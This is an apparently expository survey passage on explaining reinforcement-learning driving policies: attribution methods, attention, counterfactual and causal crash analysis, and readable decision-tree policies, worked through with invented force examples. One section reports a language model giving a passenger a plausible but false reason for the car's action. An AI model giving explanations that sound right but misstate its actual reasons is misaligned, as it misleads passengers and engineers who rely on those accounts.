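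The agent in *Interpretable End-to-end Urban Autonomous Driving with Latent Deep Reinforcement Learning* has a similar arrangement. Its policy chooses actions from a latent code of 288 numbers, which also summarizes earlier images. A decoder produces a semantic mask from the same code, but the policy never receives the mask. If the decoder leaves out something that the code contains, such as a brake light in the camera image, that information can still affect the steering.

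Memory causes the same problem in an agent that receives only forces. A recurrent network might brake because of a strong force two seconds earlier, even if all the present forces are small. The agent could then act differently at two moments with the same five forces. To explain the difference, an engineer would need the whole history of the drive, not just the present forces, and might still not know which part of it affected the action.

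Other parts of the car, such as the steering controllers in highway-env or a safety check, can affect what the car does after the policy has chosen an action. The forces may therefore help explain the policy's choice but not everything the car did, so a useful log would record the chosen action and the final command separately.

Chance also affects what the agent does, because agents trained with PPO or SAC usually draw their actions at random from the policy's probabilities. The agent with the semantic mask kept this randomness during evaluation, so it could steer differently in two identical situations. A designer can make the second premise true by having the agent always take the most likely action and by leaving out memory and extra inputs.

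### Whether a person can tell how the policy uses five numbers

Suppose the first two premises hold. A written formula produces the five forces, and a network without memory turns them into steering and acceleration. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units, which is small by current standards. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are as follows:

| Connection | Weights | Offsets | Total |
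|---|---|---|---|
| Five forces to the first layer | 5 × 64 = 320 | 64 | 384 |
| First layer to the second | 64 × 64 = 4,096 | 64 | 4,160 |
| Second layer to two outputs | 64 × 2 = 128 | 2 | 130 |
| Whole network | 4,544 | 130 | 4,674 |

A linear rule with the same inputs and outputs has ten weights and two offsets, or 12 parameters. At ten seconds per multiplication, a person could do the linear rule's ten multiplications in under two minutes. The network's 4,544 would take more than twelve hours and produce a single action, and the car chooses again a second later. By any sensible meaning of "reasonable time", the network is not simulatable. Lipton's point about size applies here too, since a network with one hidden layer of four units would have only 34 parameters, which a patient person could work through.

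Even when the inputs and the action are recorded correctly, they may fit several different reasons for the action. In the invented scene, the lane force is 0.5 to the right and the edge force is 0.014 to the right. Suppose one policy steers by 0.2 times the lane force, and another ignores the lane force and steers by 7.1 times the edge force. Both outputs are 0.10 to the right. Because the edge force also grows as the car leaves the centre of the middle lane, their outputs stay within about 6% of each other up to a metre either side of the centre.

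A person who reads the log will probably say that the car steered right because of the lane force, since it is far larger. For the second policy, this explanation is plausible but unfaithful. The mistake matters once the car moves to the centre of the left lane, where the lane force is zero and the edge force is 0.31 to the right. There the first policy steers straight, while the second steers right by 2.2, more than twenty times as hard as before. If the agent had trained only in the middle lane, its rewards and logs would have given little warning of this.

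With a linear rule, an engineer would see the problem immediately, because the weight on the lane force would be zero. In the network, the same dependence could be spread over thousands of weights, none of which represents only "edge" or "lane". Jacovi and Goldberg point out that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption could easily mislead a tester who compared the two steering policies only in familiar scenes.

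Rudin argues that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network, don't reveal what the network does with those parts. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one picture of a dog. A list of five forces has the same limitation and, unlike a saliency map, doesn't show which inputs the network used.

The paper on the semantic-mask agent acknowledges that its framework "does not provide any intuition about how it makes the decisions". A review of the field, *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), names this unexplained decision process as the method's disadvantage. The agent's policy takes 288 numbers as input and has two hidden layers of 256 units, for a total of about 140,000 parameters. A force-based policy could be thirty times smaller and have labelled inputs, but reading those inputs alone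 would still not show how it makes decisions.

### What a bottleneck of named inputs does provide

Defenders of force-based agents can accept these points and still claim three real advantages. The strongest is that a bottleneck rules out hidden causes, as in the earlier case of the leader's brake lights. Margeloiu and colleagues cite an image classifier that told huskies from wolves partly by the snow in the background. If a policy acts only on calculated forces, snow could affect it only by causing an error in the measured positions or speeds.

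Named inputs also help to locate errors. When the mask's designers examined two crashes, the masks suggested a fault in perception both times. In one crash, at an intersection, the agent hit a vehicle that was missing from the mask. In the other, a vehicle was partly in the agent's lane, but the mask placed it wholly in its own lane. Average error would have been a poor substitute for looking at the masks, because a missing car barely changes it. Over 10,000 frames, the masks differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 per colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a car covers 30 of a mask's 4,096 pixels and its absence fully changes one of the three colour values in each, leaving it out adds only 0.0024 to that mask's average.

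Forces can support the same kind of diagnosis. If the log shows no push from a car 20 m ahead, the fault lies in perception or the formula. If the forces were correct and the agent still accelerated into the car, the engineer should examine the policy or ask what the forces left out. Engineers can do this without knowing the network's weights, and it may be what they need most after a crash.

The remaining advantage is that testing the network across its input range takes little computation. Ten values for each of five forces give 100,000 combinations, and an ordinary computer can run a network of 4,674 parameters on all of them in about a second. For a list of 25 numbers, the same grid would have 10²⁵ combinations. An engineer could search the smaller grid for cases where the lane force points right and the car steers left, and would quickly find the policy that ignores the lane. The grid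 is still coarse, because ten values of the lane force correspond to positions about 0.39 m apart across a 3.5 m lane, and the network may behave differently between them. Many combinations will also never occur on a road, so the engineer has to decide which strange responses matter.

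## Finding out how the network uses its inputs

A force-based policy has so few inputs that an engineer can plot its action against them. Other methods explain one decision at a time, and some support stronger claims than others.

### Plotting the action against the forces

Twenty levels of each of five forces give 20⁵ = 3.2 million combinations, and people can't read a five-dimensional chart. The usual compromise is to vary two forces, hold the other three fixed, and colour each cell of a 20 × 20 grid according to the agent's action. Five forces form ten pairs, so ten grids with 4,000 cells in total cover every pair, and a person can look through them in a few minutes.

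For the steering policy that ignores the lane force, the colour in the lane-and-edge square changes along the edge axis but not along the lane axis.

But the ten squares cover only one in 800 of the combinations, and they can miss any behaviour that depends on three forces together. Suppose the network brakes only when the car ahead pushes back, a neighbouring car pushes sideways and the agent is above its target speed. If the engineer holds the other forces at zero, at least one of these conditions fails in every square, so the braking never appears. Other fixed values would reveal it, but covering all of them for just one pair of forces takes 20³ = 8,000 squares.

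### Dividing one decision among the inputs

An attribution scores each input's contribution to a single action. The best-known way to calculate these scores is with Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide a payoff among players according to what each player adds to every possible coalition. In a driving agent, the players are the inputs and the payoff is the action. To leave an input out of a coalition, one replaces it with a baseline value.

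Take an invented policy that reads only the speed force and the push from the car ahead, with a baseline of zero for both:

| Forces at their actual values | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Speed force only | 0.6 |
| Push from the car ahead only | −0.2 |
| Both | 0.1 |

If the speed force comes first, it adds 0.6. If it comes after the push, it raises the acceleration from −0.2 to 0.1 and so adds 0.3. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.45. The push contributes −0.2 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, an average of −0.35. The two values add up to 0.1, which is the action the policy took. For n inputs, the general formula is

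$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where S runs over all sets of inputs without input i, and f(S) is the action when only the inputs in S have their actual values. Five forces need 32 runs of the network for each baseline. A list of 25 numbers would need more than 33 million, so people usually approximate the values with a method called SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

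*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Longitudinal Control* (Liessner, Dohmen and Wiering, 2021) applies SHAP to an agent that controls only a car's speed on a single-lane road with randomly placed speed limits. The agent has seven named inputs: its speed, its previous acceleration, the current limit, the next two limits up to 150 m ahead, and the distances to them. Its policy has two hidden layers of 256 units and outputs a number from −1 for full braking to 1 for full acceleration. It therefore resembles a force-based agent.

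At 270 m into a test drive, the car was travelling at 21.7 m/s, and the limit had just risen to 33.3 m/s. SHAP starts from a base rate of 0.08, the action when all inputs are unknown. The current limit added 1.45, the car's speed subtracted 0.78, the previous acceleration added 0.09, and the other four inputs together added about 0.16. The total is 1.0, or full acceleration, which Liessner and colleagues attribute mainly to the high limit. They also plotted each input over the whole drive, coloured by its contribution. The previous acceleration acted like inertia, keeping an accelerating car accelerating, which they explain by the reward's penalty for jerky driving.

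The distance to the second speed limit had little influence, but this is weak evidence for their suggestion that the agent relies less on it. That drive never had two changes of limit within 150 m, so this input stayed at 150 m throughout. An input that never leaves its usual value gets almost no credit, even if the network might rely on it heavily on another road. They also judged the contributions by whether domain knowledge could explain them, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

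A single drive is a small sample. Pankiewicz and Kowalczyk (2022), in *Attributation Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Based Highway Driver*, statistically analysed a very large set of states and decisions from a highway agent. They related each decision to the significance and value of every input. For a force-based agent, the same analysis could show whether the push from the car ahead matters more as it grows. They use their results to find decisions that contradict human intuition, debug the network and check that the input values are correct. A contradiction is worth investigating, though the fault may lie in the attribution rather than the agent. Bellotti, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning (DRL)-Based Automated Driving Agent in Highway Simulations*, also aimed for a quantitative interpretation of their agent, which was trained in highway-env.

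A common objection to attribution methods is that every attribution depends on the baseline. With a linear rule, an input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline. If the lane force is 0.5 and its weight is 0.2, its Shapley value is 0.10 with a baseline of zero. With a baseline of 0.5, which would be the average for a car that usually drives half a metre left of centre, its Shapley value is zero. Both values are correct, because the first compares the agent's steering with what it would be in a centred car and the second compares it with the agent's usual steering.

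Forces suit a baseline of zero fairly well because zero usually has a plain meaning. A lane force of zero means the car is centred, and a speed force of zero means it is at its target speed. By contrast, a distance of zero to a pedestrian would mean a collision. The traffic force is an exception, because zero can mean either an empty road or two cars whose pushes cancel. An empty road is also an odd comparison for a car in a traffic jam, so an engineer should always report the baseline along with the scores.

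### Following the slope

Gradient methods calculate the slope of the output with respect to each input, which is how much the action would change, per unit of force, if that force rose very slightly. Ordinary neural-network software can calculate the slopes for all inputs at once.

The slope can mislead where the output has levelled off. Suppose a policy's braking is 50 times the push from the car ahead, up to a maximum of 1. Braking then reaches its maximum at a push of 0.020. In the invented scene, the push at a distance of 20 m is 0.030, so the slope is zero. This suggests that the car ahead doesn't matter, although it is the only reason the policy brakes.

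Integrated gradients avoid this by adding up the slopes on the way from a baseline b to the actual input x:

$$IG_j=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

In the braking example, the slope is 50 for the first two thirds of the way and zero for the rest. The average slope is 33.3, and multiplying it by 0.030 gives the full braking of 1.

*Q-value Path Decomposition for Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the straight line is only one of many paths from b to x, and that each path gives a different attribution method. In the policy with two forces, raising the speed force to its actual value first and the push second gives contributions of 0.6 and −0.5, while the opposite order gives 0.3 and −0.2. Averaging the contributions over the two orders gives the Shapley values.

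*How to Learn from Risk* (2022) applies integrated gradients, with a baseline of all zeros, to a driving agent that estimates the risk and the usefulness of its actions separately. Several numbers describe each neighbouring car, so the method adds up their contributions to get one score per car. The scores explain a risk estimate summed over all possible actions. A car that makes only a left lane change dangerous could therefore score highly while the agent is braking in its own lane for a different reason. The paper mentions the remedy of examining each action's risk separately.

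An engineer could also trace a force back to individual vehicles, because the formula gives each vehicle's contribution to the total. But if two trucks on either side exert equal and opposite forces, the total sideways force is zero, the same as its baseline, so nothing is attributed to either truck.

### Reading attention weights

Attention weights are part of the network's own calculation, so nobody has to work them out afterwards. Wan, Li and Kusari (2024), in *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Autonomous Vehicle Decision-Making*, added attention to a PPO agent that controls throttle and steering on a three-lane road in highway-env. Its input is five numbers for each of seven vehicles, the agent's own car and the leading and following vehicles in three lanes. The network turns the agent's own row into a list of numbers called a query, q, and every vehicle's row into a key,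 k, of the same length d. The weights are

$$\text{weights}=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{qK^{T}}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where K contains all seven keys, and softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. The network then uses them to average a third set of lists, the values. Each such calculation is called a head, and a network can have several.

Wan and colleagues tried one, two and four attention heads and chose two, which gave the most reward in training. One head followed the positions of the neighbouring vehicles, while the other concentrated on the vehicle ahead. The weights fit what a careful driver would watch. When the agent moved from the right lane to the middle one, the weight on the leading vehicle in the middle lane rose and peaked during the manoeuvre, and the weight on the vehicle directly ahead fell. The weights also grew as the leading vehicle in the target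 lane got closer.

But the attention-based agents drove less safely. Over 100 test episodes, they were generally within one second of a collision more often than the baseline agent without attention, and their nearest misses were closer. The agent with two attention heads travelled furthest without crashing, though. A designer who adds attention to make an agent explainable should therefore test its driving again.

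The weights also don't show what the network does with a vehicle. If a vehicle has a weight of 0.8 but its values are close to zero, it contributes almost nothing to the average. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether attention counts as explanation, and its problems with faithfulness, so they also looked for causes. They collected the weights from the ten seconds before each lane change and tested statistically which vehicles' weights remained related after accounting for the others. For changes to the left, the resulting graphs linked the agent's car to the leading and following vehicles in the left lane. They also contained links between other vehicles that Wan and colleagues consider spurious.

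The sensible links have not been shown to be causal, because nobody moved or removed a vehicle to see whether the agent would act differently. The weights in a head also add up to 1, so when one rises, others must fall, even if the vehicles have no effect on one another. *Reward-Conditioned Attention* (2026) examines SAC agents in scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of recorded traffic. It reports cases where, in the same scene, attention rose with risk under one reward and fell with risk under another. Findings about one agent's attention may therefore not hold for the same network trained with a different reward.

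### Changing something and running the agent again

A counterfactual test changes one thing and reruns the agent to see whether the action changes. Researchers have often skipped this step. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed work on saliency maps for agents that mostly play video games. Of the 46 claims it collected from 11 papers, only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

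Their main example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Saliency maps of trained agents often highlight the area around a tunnel through the bricks, and many interpret this as a sign that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the brick pattern, and in another version also the ball and paddle. If the interpretation were right, a similar highlight should have appeared around the tunnel's new position, but it did not. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but poor at confirming them. To make a hypothesis testable, they recommend stating which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and what behaviour should follow.

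Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game and used the game to render the resulting image. Most saliency methods instead blur or mask some pixels, which produces images that the game could never show. Someone testing a force-based agent can likewise either overwrite one force directly or move a car in the simulator so that the formulas recalculate all five forces.

Overwriting a single force can give the network inputs that no real scene would produce. If the engineer sets the lane force to zero but leaves the edge force at 0.014, the lane force places the car in the centre of the middle lane, while the edge force places it half a metre off centre. Traffic forces also change together. When a car in the next lane moves from 40 m ahead to 20 m ahead, its lengthwise push rises from 0.013 to 0.030 and its sideways push from 0.0012 to 0.0052. The network may never have received one change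 without the other, so its response to a single change could be meaningless.

This is a good reason to move cars rather than overwrite input values when testing how the agent will behave on the road. But overwriting an input is sometimes more informative, even when it describes an impossible scene. While the car stays near the centre of the middle lane, the lane-following and edge-following policies steer almost identically, so no realistic test there can tell them apart. Overwriting the lane force can, because only the lane-following policy responds to it.

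Shapley values also involve impossible scenes, since they switch forces on and off one at a time. One could avoid this by filling in each missing force with the value that the others imply. For the edge-following policy, a lane force of 0.5 implies an edge force of 0.014, so the lane force alone yields the full steering of 0.10. The edge force alone also yields 0.10, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.05. The lane force therefore gets half the credit even though the network ignores it. An engineer who wants to know which forces the network uses has to accept some impossible scenes.

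Counterfactual tests can also cover the actions of other drivers. Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025), in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*, simulate two versions of a recorded scene. In one, a neighbouring car acts as it did in reality, and in the other it continues its previous action. A planner chooses the best action for the car of interest in each version. If the two choices differ by more than a set threshold, the neighbour's action counts as a cause. The planner's choices depend on what the driver wants, so the method uses the one decision it is explaining to estimate weights for lane changes, following distance, higher and lower speed, and outside forces such as collisions. Howard and colleagues tested it on 115 scenes from German highways and report a notable improvement over their earlier method. The planner is only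 a stand-in for the driver, but with a trained agent one can run the policy itself.

The designer of such an agent also knows its reward, and can use reward decomposition to split it into parts and see which part made an action attractive. In the default highway task, overtaking at 25 m/s earns 0.2 more per second for speed than queueing at 20 m/s and 0.03 less for lane position, so the agent changes lane for the sake of speed. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, object that this doesn't show how the network gets from the state to the action. Their method extracts factors from the state and trains them to be few, to overlap as little as possible, and together to account for the action or reward. The five forces would do badly on overlap, because the lane and edge forces both measure the car's sideways position.

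### Explanations written by a language model

Passengers are unlikely to read Shapley values, so some designers have a language model put the agent's decisions into words. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (Braoui, Bouali and Farhi, 2026) describes a system in which a passenger can ask the car to drive fast, drive comfortably or stop. The agent drives in SUMO on a road with one lane in each direction. Its eight inputs are the passenger's request, its own speed, the speed limit, the gap to the vehicle ahead, that vehicle's relative speed, the distance to the next traffic light, the light's colour and the distance to a crossing pedestrian. The agent can change its speed by up to 3 m/s at each step.

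The language model, GPT-4.1-mini, is used partly to check whether the car's action conflicts with the request. If it does, another prompt has the model write a short, reassuring explanation from the request, a description of the action and a written summary of the surroundings within 50 m. The model does not receive the network's weights, the network's action values or any attribution. The prompt tells it to name the most safety-relevant reason nearby, so its explanation is a guess about why a sensible driver would have done the same.

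Braoui and colleagues did not test whether these explanations were faithful. They measured only how accurately the model interpreted requests. It interpreted 32 of 33 correctly and misclassified one request to stop as a request for comfort. They judged the explanations qualitatively, from examples. In one, the explanation given to the passenger was that the car was accelerating "to smoothly merge with traffic ahead", although the road had a single lane in that direction and the agent could not steer.

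Even a sensible explanation may name the wrong input. To teach the agent to stop at red lights, Braoui and colleagues placed an invisible vehicle of zero length at the stop line, so that the agent could approach it as it would any vehicle ahead. A trained policy might therefore slow down in response to the gap to this vehicle and ignore the light's colour. The explanation "We're approaching a traffic light" would then describe the road correctly but give the wrong reason for slowing down. One could easily test the explanation's faithfulness by changing the colour to green, leaving the other seven inputs unchanged and seeing whether the agent still brakes.

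### Explaining a single crash

After a crash, an investigator usually wants to know which objects on the road led to it. People ordinarily call something a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, but this test fails when two causes are each sufficient. If either of two obstacles alone would have made the car crash, removing one would not prevent the crash, so neither counts as a cause. Actual causality, a mathematical theory of causes in specific past events, can deal with such cases. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers past obstacles using lidar.

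Their explanation of a crash is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. The track's shape stays the same, and obstacles the car's sensors never detected cannot be part of the explanation. In their tests, a crash counts as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. In one example, removing an obstacle still leaves a crash, but elsewhere on the track, so the remaining obstacles don't explain the original crash.

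The exhaustive method simulates the drive with every possible subset of the observed obstacles, and the number of subsets doubles with each one. To save time, Elimelech and colleagues first run a sample of drives with random obstacles removed and estimate each obstacle's responsibility. This is 1 if removing that obstacle alone changes the outcome, ½ if another has to go with it, and so on. The program then adds obstacles in order of responsibility until the crash recurs, and can finish by searching within that set for a smaller one. The medians for 32 crashes, with 200 sampled drives for the guided searches, were:

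| Obstacles on the track | Simulated drives, exhaustive search | Drives, guided search with final reduction | Drives, guided search without it | Obstacles in the explanation, with and without reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 237 | 205 | 2 and 5 |
| 9 | 192 | 342 | 206 | 2.5 and 6 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 335 | 207 | 3 and 7 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 399 | 207 | 3 and 7.5 |

To find the smallest explanations, the method needs about two thirds less computation than the exhaustive search when there are 15 obstacles, but more when there are few. This reduction is smaller than the "orders of magnitude" that The Brighter Side of News reported in *Why do self-driving cars crash?* Using only 100 sampled drives and no final reduction cuts the computation at 15 obstacles to about a tenth, but the median explanation then contains 9.5 obstacles instead of 3.

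Removing an obstacle is a crude change, and it often gives several obstacles the same responsibility. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, therefore move obstacles instead. If d is the smallest change to the scene that involves an obstacle and alters the outcome, the obstacle's responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{1+d}$$

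In one crash, removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented the collision, so all five had a responsibility of 1. With the new measure, the three that made up the explanation scored 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two scored 0.38 and 0.36. Yaacov and colleagues tested both measures on 100 crashes for each of 15 kinds of track in two simulators, with 10 to 14 obstacles. The distance-based ranking consistently needed fewer simulated drives to find an explanation.

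Both methods treat the network as a black box, so they can identify the obstacles that caused a crash but not the inputs that made the car turn. They also assume that the agent always drives the same way in the same scene, which would rule out an agent that picks its actions at random.

If a force-based agent has no memory and always acts the same way on the same inputs, an engineer could also compare the original drive with one that has an obstacle removed. The car follows the same path at the same speed in both drives until the actions first differ. The lane, edge and speed forces are therefore equal at that moment, so only the lengthwise and sideways pushes from obstacles can have changed the action. If both pushes differ, the engineer can swap them between the drives one at a time to see which one the network responded to.

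## Policies whose decision rule can itself be read

All of these tests give indirect evidence of how a network uses its inputs. A designer can avoid needing them by replacing the network with a rule that a person can follow. If that rule controls the car, it is also a faithful explanation of what the car does. However, it is hard to find a rule that is short enough to read and still drives well.

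### Linear and fuzzy rules

A linear rule multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print one in full for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The rule calculates three scores from the car's position p and velocity v, and the highest score decides the action:

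| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Push left | 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575 |
| No push | −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63 |
| Push right | −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054 |

Near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, a car moving left at v = −0.02 gets scores of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the rule pushes left. At v = 0.02 the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the rule pushes right. The rule pushes the car the way it is already moving, and a reader can check this with a calculator.

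A linear rule steers by a weighted sum of the driving forces, as the old potential-field controllers did, except that training now sets the weights. The car can still get stuck behind a slower one, because when every sideways force is zero, no choice of weights makes it steer. A constant offset would make it steer, but it would also pull the car sideways all the time.

Fuzzy rules allow conditions to be partly true. Suppose one rule is "if the push from the car ahead is strong, brake at 3 m/s²" and another is "if it is weak, hold speed". The designer sets a push of 0.010 as not strong at all and 0.030 as fully strong, with the degree rising evenly in between. A push of 0.0135 is then 0.175 strong and 0.825 weak, and the weighted average of the two rules is braking at 0.53 m/s². Each rule is easy to read, and the action changes smoothly. But several rules usually apply at once, and a person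 has to weigh them all. With three grades for each of five forces, a complete set has 243 rules.

### A decision tree over the five forces

A decision tree applies one test after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the action. The following invented tree has depth two, so every decision takes two tests. It first compares the backward push from traffic with 0.010, then compares the speed force with a threshold that depends on the first result.

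| Backward push from traffic | Speed force | Acceleration (m/s²) | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.010 | Up to 0 | 5 × speed force | 0.2 × lane force |
| Up to 0.010 | Above 0 | 10 × speed force | 0.2 × lane force |
| Above 0.010 | Up to 0.20 | −40 × push | 0.2 × lane force |
| Above 0.010 | Above 0.20 | 0 | 0.1 to the left |

In the running example, the push is 0.0135, above 0.010, and the speed force is 0.067, below 0.20. The third row therefore applies, so the acceleration is −40 × 0.0135 = −0.54 m/s² and the steering is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the right.

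The explanation is now complete from inputs to action. The car slows down because the push from traffic exceeds 0.010 and the car is not yet more than 6 m/s below its target speed. If that push were below 0.010, the car would accelerate at 0.67 m/s². The car steers right because the lane force points right. The edge force and the sideways push from traffic have no effect because neither appears in the tree.

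A reader can also find faults before the car drives. In the fourth row, the car moves left after traffic has slowed it down, but no test checks whether the left lane is free. A second fault is at the first threshold, where a push of 0.010 corresponds to a gap of about 44 m. As the agent closes to that distance, its acceleration drops from 0.67 to −0.40 m/s². If it then falls back beyond 44 m, it speeds up again, so it may alternate between speeding up and slowing down.

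Hazards that the rule omits are harder to spot. When the slower car is only 5.6 m ahead, the push is still 0.0135, so the tree also brakes at 0.54 m/s² there. Avoiding a collision takes 3.2 m/s², so the car crashes even though its rule is readable.

### Training a tree directly

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy through small adjustments that follow a slope, but a tree with sharp tests has no useful slope. Moving the first threshold from 0.010 to 0.011 changes nothing for a car whose push is 0.0135, so training gets no indication of whether the move was an improvement. *SPOT* (2025), a method for optimizing tree policies, names this as a main obstacle.

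Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, get round it with Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs). They start from a soft tree, in which each test weighs all the inputs x and gives a probability instead of a yes or no:

$$y=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\alpha\,(w\cdot x-b)\right)}$$

Here w holds the weights, b is the threshold and α sets how sharp the test is. A soft tree follows both branches and blends the leaves according to their probabilities. A small change in a weight shifts the blend slightly, so the tree can be trained with gradients. But a person can't read the trained tree, because every input affects every test and every leaf affects the action.

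Earlier researchers trained a soft tree, then simplified it by keeping one input per test and making each test a strict yes or no. This produces a different policy from the one they trained. ICCTs simplify the tree at every step of training, so the rewards used in training come from the readable tree's actions.

An example from Paleja and colleagues has inputs 2 and 3, weights 2 and 1, a threshold of 1 and α = 1. The soft test computes 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 − 1 = 6, which gives a probability of 0.998. The first simplification keeps only the larger weight, which gives 2 × 2 − 1 = 3 and a probability of 0.95. The second replaces the probability with a yes. The simplified test checks only whether the first input is above 0.5.

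To keep a slope, the program uses the "straight-through trick",

$$h=h_{\text{hard}}+h_{\text{soft}}-\text{stop}(h_{\text{soft}})$$

where stop(·) keeps a number's value but makes the program treat it as a constant when it calculates slopes. The two soft terms cancel in value, so the car acts on the hard choice. Only the middle term has a slope, so training follows the soft one.

The method keeps the input with the largest weight, so the scale of the inputs matters. For example, a lane force of 0.5 with a weight of 1 contributes 0.5, while a push of 0.0135 with a weight of 10 contributes 0.135, yet the method would keep the push. A designer who used it with forces should first bring them to a similar scale.

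Each leaf of an ICCT holds a linear controller, which the designer can limit to a chosen number of inputs. A leaf with no inputs always outputs the same action. Most formulas in the invented tree use one input. An ICCT adds random variation to its actions during training, but once deployed it always gives the same action for the same inputs.

### What the trees achieved

Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs on two standard control exercises and four driving tasks. In the driving tasks, the inputs were positions, speeds and lane data, not forces. In lane keeping, the agent steers along a curving lane. In the other three, it smooths simulated traffic on a single-lane ring, on a multi-lane ring where it can also change lanes, and on a figure-eight with an intersection. The table gives average rewards over five training runs, where higher is better.

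| Task | ICCT, two inputs per leaf formula | ICCT, all inputs | Largest network | Tree imitating that network | Soft tree simplified after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 | 1,000.0 | 776.6 | 5.0 |
| Lunar lander | 258.4 | 300.5 | 298.5 | 184.7 | −451.6 |
| Lane keeping | 458.5 | 476.6 | 478.2 | 395.2 | −43,526.0 |
| Single-lane ring | 121.9 | 120.7 | 121.7 | 121.5 | 68.1 |
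| Multi-lane ring | 1,280.4 | 1,248.6 | 1,011.9 | 1,249.4 | 664.5 |
| Figure-eight | 1,088.6 | 994.1 | 1,104.3 | 1,113.8 | 322.9 |

The last column shows why the timing of the simplification matters. In lane keeping, the soft tree scored 464.7 before its conversion.

Paleja and colleagues report gains of up to 33% in driving and 300 to 600 times fewer parameters, but both figures depend on which networks the trees are compared with. The 33% comes from the multi-lane ring, where the best ICCT scored 1,280.8 and three networks of different sizes averaged 966. The best of those networks scored 1,239.5, so the gain over it is only about 3%. The reduction in parameters is relative to the largest network, which had 83,458 on that task against 269 for the best tree. The tree still scored slightly higher than the best network while using about a twelfth of its 3,266 parameters, which is a strong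 result for a policy that people can read.

They also ran a trained tree in a 14-car figure-eight on the Robotarium, a laboratory of small robots that researchers can use remotely. A screen highlighted the active path through the tree as the robot drove. This showed that the policy and its explanation can run together on hardware, but it did not measure safety.

Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, tested agents on simulated stretches of real highways. On one modelled on Interstate 94 in Michigan, the agent joined at the first ramp and left at the last. A 49-parameter tree with four leaves and two inputs per leaf formula earned the highest reward, 911 against 907 for the best network, with no collisions or unsafe lane changes in ten drives. The other four trees made between 7 and 30 unsafe lane changes. The worst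 also had four leaves but only one input per formula, so making the rule slightly easier to read may have made the driving much less safe. Paleja and colleagues found these lane changes by counting them in simulation, as they did for the networks.

In the same paper, 34 people worked out a policy's output by hand from a tree, from the same tree written as a paragraph, and from a network. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network, and faster with either version of the tree. This supports the claim that people can simulate small trees, but it doesn't show that they would notice a wrong action.

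Small size also helps with formal checks. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of the inputs, so a program can go through the leaves and calculate the range of actions in each. Paleja and colleagues show that the time this takes grows in proportion to the number of tests times the number of inputs. In the invented tree, a person can see by eye that the car never accelerates when the push is above 0.010, because the two rows that apply give a negative number and zero. The same kind of check is much harder for a neural network, and the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size.

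### Fitting a tree or program to a trained network

A designer who already has a good network can fit a readable policy to it, for example by recording the network's drives and training a tree to predict its actions. A tree trained only on these recordings makes small errors, which lead it into scenes that the network never reached and for which it has no examples. DAgger (dataset aggregation) lets the tree drive, records the action the network would have taken in each scene, adds these actions to the data and fits the tree again. In the 2022 lane-keeping test, a tree of 256 leaves fitted to recorded drives scored −359, while a DAgger tree of only 16 leaves scored 395.

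VIPER, introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), adds a weight for how much each scene matters. *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends it to several agents, gives the weight as

$$V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

the value of the scene under the network's policy minus the value of the worst action there. Suppose the best action is worth 10 on an open road and the worst 9.8, while behind a close car the worst is worth −90. The weights are 0.2 and 100, so the tree is fitted mainly to the scene where a mistake would be costly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's, though still not the best possible for their size.

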